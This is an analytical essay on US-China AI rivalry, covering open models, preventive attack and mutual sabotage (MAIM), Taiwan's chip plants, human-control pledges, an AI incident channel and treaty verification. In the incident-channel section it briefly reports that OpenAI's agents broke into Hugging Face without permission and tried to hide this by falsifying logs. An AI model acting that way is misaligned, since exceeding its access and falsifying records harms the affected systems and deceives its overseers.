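Rivalry gives the leading state reason to keep its models secret, while the states behind it have reason to release theirs, though this can change as they catch up. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies, many of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk, exports of 14 would be banned and exports of the other 26 would need a licence. Companies must already register any export of these technologies while officials consider comments on the draft. It is unclear what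 counts as exporting a model, and therefore whether the draft would restrict the publication of weights. But it suggests that Beijing has begun to want to guard its AI as well as spread it.

American companies are becoming more guarded too. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though competitors, have shared information since April about attempts to copy their models. Such secrecy may preserve a lead, but it also leaves rival governments guessing how large the lead is.

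The US government has been more cautious about restricting the publication of models. The Treasury secretary said the administration supports open-source AI but not the theft of American technology. The House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, which would protect those systems but would not stop anyone else from downloading the models. Semafor's technology editor argues that governments cannot stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences.

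### The case for open models

Open models help defenders who cannot get privileged access. A hospital can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company, and independent researchers can examine a model without asking its developer. Attackers can use the same models, so the benefit goes mostly to owners who repair their systems quickly.

Open models also limit the power of whoever controls the best closed ones. If two or three companies were the only source of advanced AI, they or their government could cut off a foreign country, a political opponent or an industry. But nobody can withdraw an open model that a country has already copied. This gives countries some protection against being cut off, though the leader would still be months ahead and would probably have more chips.

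The argument is weakest for capabilities that have no quick defence. A company can fix a software flaw within days, but a government cannot protect its population from a new pathogen that fast. Developers therefore have good reason to test a model's ability to help with biological weapons more strictly than its hacking skill, and to finish the tests before they publish the model.

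## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI project?

A nuclear power is unlikely to bomb another nuclear power's data centres to stop its AI research, but it may well spy on the research and secretly sabotage it. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. The arguments about such attacks draw on bargaining theory, the history of nuclear weapons and how easily one state could see and disrupt another's work.

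### Why an expected shift in power can cause a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer. Fearon's 1995 article explains how states can miss such a deal by misjudging each other's strength, and how they can miss it even when both judge correctly. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep sharing fairly, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies it to advanced AI.

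Suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would get all of it permanently. One state is declining. It would win a war today with probability p, but if it waits, its chance of winning falls by Δ and never recovers. War would reduce its benefits by c every year, and it values next year's benefits at δ times this year's.

- Fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ). The state gets p − c a year on average, and 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.
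- Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). The rising state can hand over everything this year, but from next year it need offer only what its weaker rival could win by fighting.

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting, a condition that simplifies to δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c). With p = 0.5, c = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, a fall of about 0.09 in its chance of winning is enough. At these values, fighting is worth 2. If the state's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 40 percent, waiting is worth at most 1.9, even if the rival concedes everything for a year.

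If the losses from war rise to c = 0.4, fighting is worth only 1 to the state. It could get the same by taking everything this year and nothing afterwards, so no fall in its chances, however large, would justify an attack.

The exception is a state that considers subjection worse than losing everything at stake. If it values life under a rival's control at −0.5 a year, taking everything this year and submitting afterwards is worth −3.5. It would then fight even at c = 0.8, provided that defeat meant losing the stake but not its independence. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the relevant fear, that the United States would use a decisive lead to threaten another country's survival.

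### When the rival has nuclear weapons

Between nuclear powers, most of the expected cost of an attack comes from the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the other costs come to 0.1, and a nuclear war would cost the attacker ten times the stake every year. If the attack has a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, c is 0.3, and the state attacks if it expects its chances to fall by nine points. If the risk is 3 percent, c is 0.4 and the state never attacks. The decision therefore depends on whether the risk is 2 or 3 percent, which no adviser could reliably determine.

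The state would also be unsure what an attack would prevent. Patell and Guest point out that America's rivals may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample them. In the example with c = 0.3, suppose that a lead used this way would leave the rival with nothing, and that otherwise the balance would stay as it is. The rival attacks only if it thinks it is more than 44 percent likely to be left with nothing. If it gives each of the three conditions a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall chance is 34 percent and it waits. At 80 percent each, the overall chance is 51 percent and it attacks.

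Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and still chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and an AI project is unlikely to provide such clear evidence.

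### The idea of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They argue that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to disrupt. A rival could respond with increasing severity:

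1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly interferes with training so that the model performs badly.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply through computer networks.
4. It strikes the data centres physically.
5. It widens the conflict or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could avoid sabotage by putting its computers underground, since construction would take years longer, cost far more and be exposed to spies and saboteurs throughout. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain in advance which actions would provoke which response. They want large data centres built far from cities, an idea borrowed from Cold War plans to spare cities in a nuclear war.

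MAIM depends on acting before a rival's AI project is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on threatening to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts show that governments do make preventive attacks on technology they fear. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, so these cases are little evidence of whether a state would attack China or the United States, which both have them.

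### Seeing progress and drawing a line

A state can carry out this threat only if it knows when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, says the central assumption is that outsiders can detect a certain level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than humans. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, but AI development does not. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

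Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state crosses a line when its AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years. They also argue that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on vital infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

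But a laboratory could automate its research without any change visible from outside, whereas everyone would notice if the power grid failed. The automation may also be gradual. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have less certain figures.

Even a state that can monitor a rival's AI project may not fear it enough to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American projects closely, because the projects' security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. It notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain sceptical, China will have less reason to attack, and the United States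 will have less reason to believe a Chinese threat to do so.

### Reaching the computers

The RAND essay argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think conventional weapons could reach the most advanced projects, because these need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily.

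Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 support both sides of this dispute. Relatively small weapons disabled several large sites, yet Yandex soon restored most of its cloud services elsewhere. Ukraine was also already at war with Russia and within drone range of the targets. A state would have to start a war to strike data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

A preventive attack that destroyed a rival's computers would mostly delay its project, because its researchers would remember their methods and a copy of the model weights could survive in another building. In the bargaining example, with δ = 0.9, delaying the shift in power by one year is worth a tenth as much as preventing it for good, and a five-year delay is worth about 41 percent as much. A war harms the attacker nearly as much whether it delays the shift or prevents it. Secret sabotage that a state can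 repeat every year with little harm to itself is a much better way to delay a rival than an air strike.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND object that a government that stops its own project loses about as much as if a rival had destroyed it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop, especially if the sabotage might fail. A government that expected a 30 percent chance of losing its project and a 70 percent chance of dominating its rivals would probably continue.

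Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat could still be useful. It could push a state towards less dangerous research methods or make it spend money on protection instead of chips. If the state ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would only slow a race and make it more expensive, which is less than the word "deterrence" suggests.

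Critics also fear that a government acting on poor intelligence would attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence causes this danger and that clear warnings would reduce it. They concede that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing their rivals' best models. But they expect governments to become "more accepting" of sabotage as they grasp what superintelligence could do. If sabotage became normal, it could lead to more attacks on projects that posed no such danger. It could also lead to more retaliation for accidents, because a laboratory may not know at first whether an engineer's mistake or a foreign agency ruined its training run.

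*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that in a simple game where the United States and China choose only once, the main equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. This supports the fear that sabotage would become routine. Cooperation becomes possible when the game includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States rely less on controlling its rivals' progress, make its own systems more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled forces, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less dangerous.

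### Attacking to keep a lead

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge war unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one, so the state that is ahead may have more reason to attack than the one behind.

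The bargaining model suggests why a state with AGI might attack a rival that is still developing it. If AGI gave the state an 80 percent chance of winning a war and reduced the cost of war to 0.1, it would attack to avoid a fall of little more than three percentage points in that chance, compared with nine in the evenly matched example. The rival would also not yet have AGI to defend itself with. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. A leader may hope to stay ahead peacefully, or may not want to start a war.

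A later version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions about how likely an attack is. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also give them a reason to attack.

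### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this problem to argue against an American race to superintelligence. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. An American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia, and either might risk a limited attack on it, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. The paper adds that the winner of the race might lose control of its AI, or that the few people in charge of it might overthrow democracy at home.

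They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and find a flaw in each:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race.
- It might keep the project secret. But the project's buildings, electricity, supplies and staff would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

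The United States loses its lead if spies can steal its research, but if better security stops them, its rivals may decide that they have to attack. Concentrating the work in a few guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

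| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 given to mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, still more than racing alone, the state should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Katzke and Futerman are right that even a mild preference for restraint makes cooperation possible, but cooperation then requires much more trust than it would with a strong preference.

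The argument is strongest against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. They can't consistently claim that superintelligence would let the United States dominate China and also assume that China would let it happen. The argument is weaker against people who want better AI for ordinary economic or military reasons, because a rival would have less to fear. The risk of nuclear war should also make China hesitate, as in the bargaining model. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players were not risking their own cities.

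### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A blockade of Taiwan could slow American AI without an attack on the United States itself, so Chinese leaders might consider it less dangerous than attacking American data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

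A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would stop new chips from arriving but would leave existing computers running. Suppose American companies have ten units of computing power and add five a year, all from Taiwan, while Chinese companies have three and add one a year from their own factories. After two years without a blockade, the Americans would have 20 units and the Chinese five. With a blockade, the Americans would still have ten, twice as many as the Chinese. China would have reduced the American lead, but it would have risked war with the United States and the loss of much of its foreign trade. Capturing Taiwan's chip plants would probably not help China much, because they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

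American policy affects this calculation in ways Washington may not intend. Export controls are a peaceful way to try to stop a rival from becoming stronger. But the less access China has to chips made in Taiwan, the less it loses if production there stops. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres reduces that access further. New chip plants in the United States would make it less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but while they were being built, Chinese leaders might see their leverage disappearing and feel pressure to use it soon.

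China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and Beijing has many other reasons to start or avoid a war over the island. AI is more likely to affect when China acts, or how far each side goes once a crisis has begun, than to cause a war. Beijing currently seems mainly interested in spreading existing AI through its economy and armed forces, so it has little reason to risk a war over chips unless it becomes convinced that an American laboratory is close to a decisive lead.

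## What limits have states agreed, and can they be checked?

The United States and China have agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and, more vaguely, that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. They have also promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. These understandings are not treaties, and neither government can check whether the other keeps them. At the United Nations, countries have given themselves two more years to write rules on autonomous weapons but have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

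### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Switzerland in May 2024, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudent and responsible development of military AI.

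The sentence on nuclear weapons is still the most precise thing the two countries have agreed about AI, but it is narrow. A president who personally orders a launch complies with it even if a model produced the warning, the list of targets and the only advice he read.

In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to propose a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi visited the White House a few days later. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the summaries both governments published afterwards. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese summary was less definite about the talks, which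 the two sides "can continue", but it added that they would "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control".

The United States and China may not mean the same thing by misuse. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so it might count a model that helps dissidents as misuse. The two governments also use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's summary, however, calls it AI.

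On 10 November Bessent said that work on the dialogue had "begun" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month, or any results from one.

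The main source for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen is an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. He said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he limited this to major operations, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI "under human control", and did not mention armed forces.

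| Date | What the leaders agreed | Where the wording comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Summaries by both governments |
| September 2026 | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI; a channel for incidents | A White House fact sheet and a Chinese summary with different emphases |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview |

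Even the stronger version of the Shenzhen promise would change very little. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, complies because a person approves each strike. A Chinese copy of the V2U, the Russian drone that probably picks its own targets, could comply too, since a person launches it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions people must make, because commanders under pressure may otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

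Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had previously opposed such rules. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel could do

The channel is meant for events like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but the governments have not said publicly what would trigger an alert. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, would include any case in which an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack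 that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot pass on warnings it has not received. Someone with technical training would also have to be on duty to judge the reports. A week before the Shenzhen talks ended, the public still did not know who that would be or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no answer on 17 November either.

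A warning helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose Chinese investigators trace an intrusion to an American laboratory and think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would always make that call after an accident, and half the time after an attack, the call should raise the investigators' estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to only 67 percent. If Washington also hands over the agents' records, which it would always do after an accident but only one time in ten after an attack, the estimate should rise to 91 percent.

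The records are therefore more useful than the call, but they also show a rival how the laboratory works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government could also pass on false records without knowing it. According to Reuters, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

An incident channel also works only if both sides answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often treated such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel matters most.

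### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between the two, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

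During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow made several agreements to prevent misunderstandings and clashes. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1972 they agreed on rules to keep their warships from colliding or staging mock attacks on each other. Neither agreement removed any weapons. Each navy could see for itself whether the other was obeying the 1972 rules, but misbehaviour by an AI model is much harder to see.

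Lonergan thinks both countries have a reason to try because, although they are competing hard, they share a concern about how AI might affect nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of miscalculation and escalation. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, is less hopeful. He suggests that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

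Her description fits the September agreements well. The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after her article, is slightly different, because a promise never to let AI act alone in major operations would restrict what an army may do. It would be a form of arms control if the two governments wrote it down, defined "major" and found a way to check it, but so far they have done none of these.

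### Russia and the other nuclear powers

Russia has made no comparable agreement with the United States about AI. The closest is a January 2022 statement by the UN Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers. Each said it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against "unauthorised or unintended" use of nuclear weapons, according to the Spanish text in Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*. The statement does not mention AI, and an automatic launch that leaders had approved in advance would arguably be neither unauthorised nor unintended.

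Britain, France and the United States went further later that year, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends their promise to warnings and advice, which the 2024 American and Chinese pledge leaves out. China has made only that narrower pledge. North Korea's law, in contrast, provides for automatic retaliation.

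Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had a chance to extend the commitment on human control to Russia in Shenzhen, where all three met for the first time. Their declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. The declaration does not mention AI, as the Greek news site Newsbomb noted when it published the text. If the promised talks take place, a sentence on human control would be an obvious early request. Russia would give up little by agreeing to it, since even Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, left the last step to a crew.

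### Two more years in Geneva

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. At their 2023 meeting, they told a group of experts to consider what rules might contain, but not to negotiate any. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban on these weapons, reports in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that Russia had held up the meeting for more than a day by refusing to confirm its rules of procedure.

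Support for real negotiations then grew. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week at the experts' session in March 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The committee votes by majority, so opponents could not block the resolution.

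The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss autonomous weapons, but did not reach a binding agreement. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on one, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which uses drones that can finish an attack on their own, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua. The chair cancelled some formal sessions because of Russian objections to procedure, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

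The states agreed that the experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. An unnamed diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to the Greek site InfoCom. That seems fair, because the states have moved from discussing what rules might contain to writing them, but any of the 128 states can still refuse the result in 2028.

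The experts also have to settle what human control means. Early in 2026, delegates complained that their draft had lost agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. China has taken a much narrower view. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody could stop after launch, and few armies want to buy such weapons.

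The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the convention's ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. But few armies needed blinding lasers, whereas every army in Ukraine faces daily jamming and so has reason to want drones that work without a pilot. Some observers suggest leaving the convention and writing a treaty among willing states, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five countries that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025.

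A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has sought weaker commitments, and support has recently fallen. At Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding plan. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, Reuters reported, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. An army could have followed most of these principles without giving up any of its systems. The United States and China both declined to sign.

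### What inspectors could see

Inspectors are best at checking things that are large, rare and hard to move. Under the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, they could visit a base, pick a missile and count its warheads. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power needed to train a frontier model. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, so inspectors could compare production and sales records with the chips they found in each data centre.

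Electricity use also reveals large projects. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. But 750 chips, roughly the threshold in the November rule on overseas data centres, need only about one megawatt, which a large office building might also use.

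Inspectors who find the chips still cannot tell what they are doing, because the same machines can train a model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later check these against the developer's account of its training. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a state secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those chips (1 − 0.99^300). The sample needed is nearly the same size for a million chips as for 100,000.

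The method works only if the inspectors know about all the chips and the snapshots are genuine. The United States suspects companies of smuggling chips it controls by law, so it evidently doesn't know where all of them are. A state could also hide 10,000 chips next to a steelworks, where their 14 megawatts of power use would be hard to notice.

| What an agreement might limit | What inspectors could check | What they would probably miss |
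| --- | --- | --- |
| Stocks of advanced chips | Factory output, sales and declared data centres | Smuggled chips at secret sites |
| Size of training runs | Power use and the chips' own records | Better methods that need less computing power |
| Military use of a model | Contracts and written rules | A copy on an isolated network |
| Autonomous weapons | A drone's sensors, computer and radio | Software that the army installs later |
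| Human control of strikes | Procedures and exercises | Whether an officer really considers the advice |

The limits in the last three rows are the hardest to check, and they include most of what governments have discussed so far. A permitted model that summarises supply reports can also propose targets, and its weights don't show which task it is used for. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot's approval, then remove that requirement with a software update on the day war begins. Even when a log proves that an officer pressed a button, inspectors can't tell from it whether he had time to disagree.

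Algorithms are almost as hard to monitor. If researchers find a method that halves the computing power a model needs, developers can build a model within a treaty's computing limit that would previously have exceeded it. The treaty's members would then have to lower the limit, but the country that found the method would have reason to keep it secret.

### Proving that you will hold back

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, rather than how rivals could inspect American AI. One way is a costly signal, an action that a government with bad intentions would lose too much by taking. The simplest is "tying hands", in which a government makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

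They see two serious difficulties. A lead in AI might make the penalty for breaking the promise trivial (the "power shift" problem), and the government that made the promise might become more aggressive or be replaced by one that is (the "type shift" problem). Suppose the United States would lose trade and alliances worth 5 if it broke the promise. A government that would gain 2 from dominating its rivals would keep its word, but one that would gain 100 would break it. Both would make the promise today, so the rivals learn nothing from hearing it. American voters might not punish the breach either, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

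Their second approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make domination very difficult or impossible, whatever a later government wanted. They consider hardware mechanisms that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. For example, a chip might run a model only with a code that several parties had to supply. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour. More speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically.

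A guarantee of this kind raises the inspection problem again. China would have to examine the chips closely enough to be sure they had no hidden override, and the Pentagon would worry that China had learned from the examination how to disable them. No government is known to have offered such a guarantee.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example of preventive war, the rival attacked because it put its chance of being left with nothing at 51 percent, above the 44 percent threshold for attacking. If promises and legal limits persuaded the rival that the chance of the United States abusing a decisive lead was 65 percent rather than 80, its overall chance of being left with nothing would fall to about 42 percent, and it would wait. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more feasible when the rival is uncertain than when it is convinced of the worst.

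Some Americans would see such reassurance as an undue concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that it is meant to protect the United States from a very damaging war, even one it would probably win. They add that Washington sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of victory.

### Do limits bind only the honest?

The usual objection to all these limits is that honest states will keep them and dishonest ones will cheat. The Soviet Union cheated in this way when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A democracy with a free press and engineers who talk about their work would also find it harder to hide a forbidden AI project than China or Russia would.

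Some limits are worth observing even if the other side cheats. One is keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons. If Russia let a computer launch its missiles, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same and would add the risk of its own false alarms. A country also has reason to warn a rival about an escaped agent, even if it does not trust the rival to do the same, since the alternative is to be blamed for an attack.

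Limits on training are different, because a country that cheats could get ahead. But inspections need not catch every violation as long as they keep violations small. Suppose two countries pause their largest training runs, and one secretly continues at a quarter of its former pace. If inspectors discover this after eight months, that country has gained about two months of progress, much less than it would need to disarm a nuclear power. If they never discover it, its lead keeps growing, so a long pause requires far better inspection than a short one.

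The objection is strongest for autonomous weapons. A drone that can choose its own target after losing its radio link gives an army an immediate advantage on the battlefield, and the army can deny using it. A country that kept the rule would lose more drones to jamming, and perhaps more soldiers. Until investigators can reliably show from wreckage whether a person or the drone chose the target, governments at war will be very reluctant to accept a ban on such drones.
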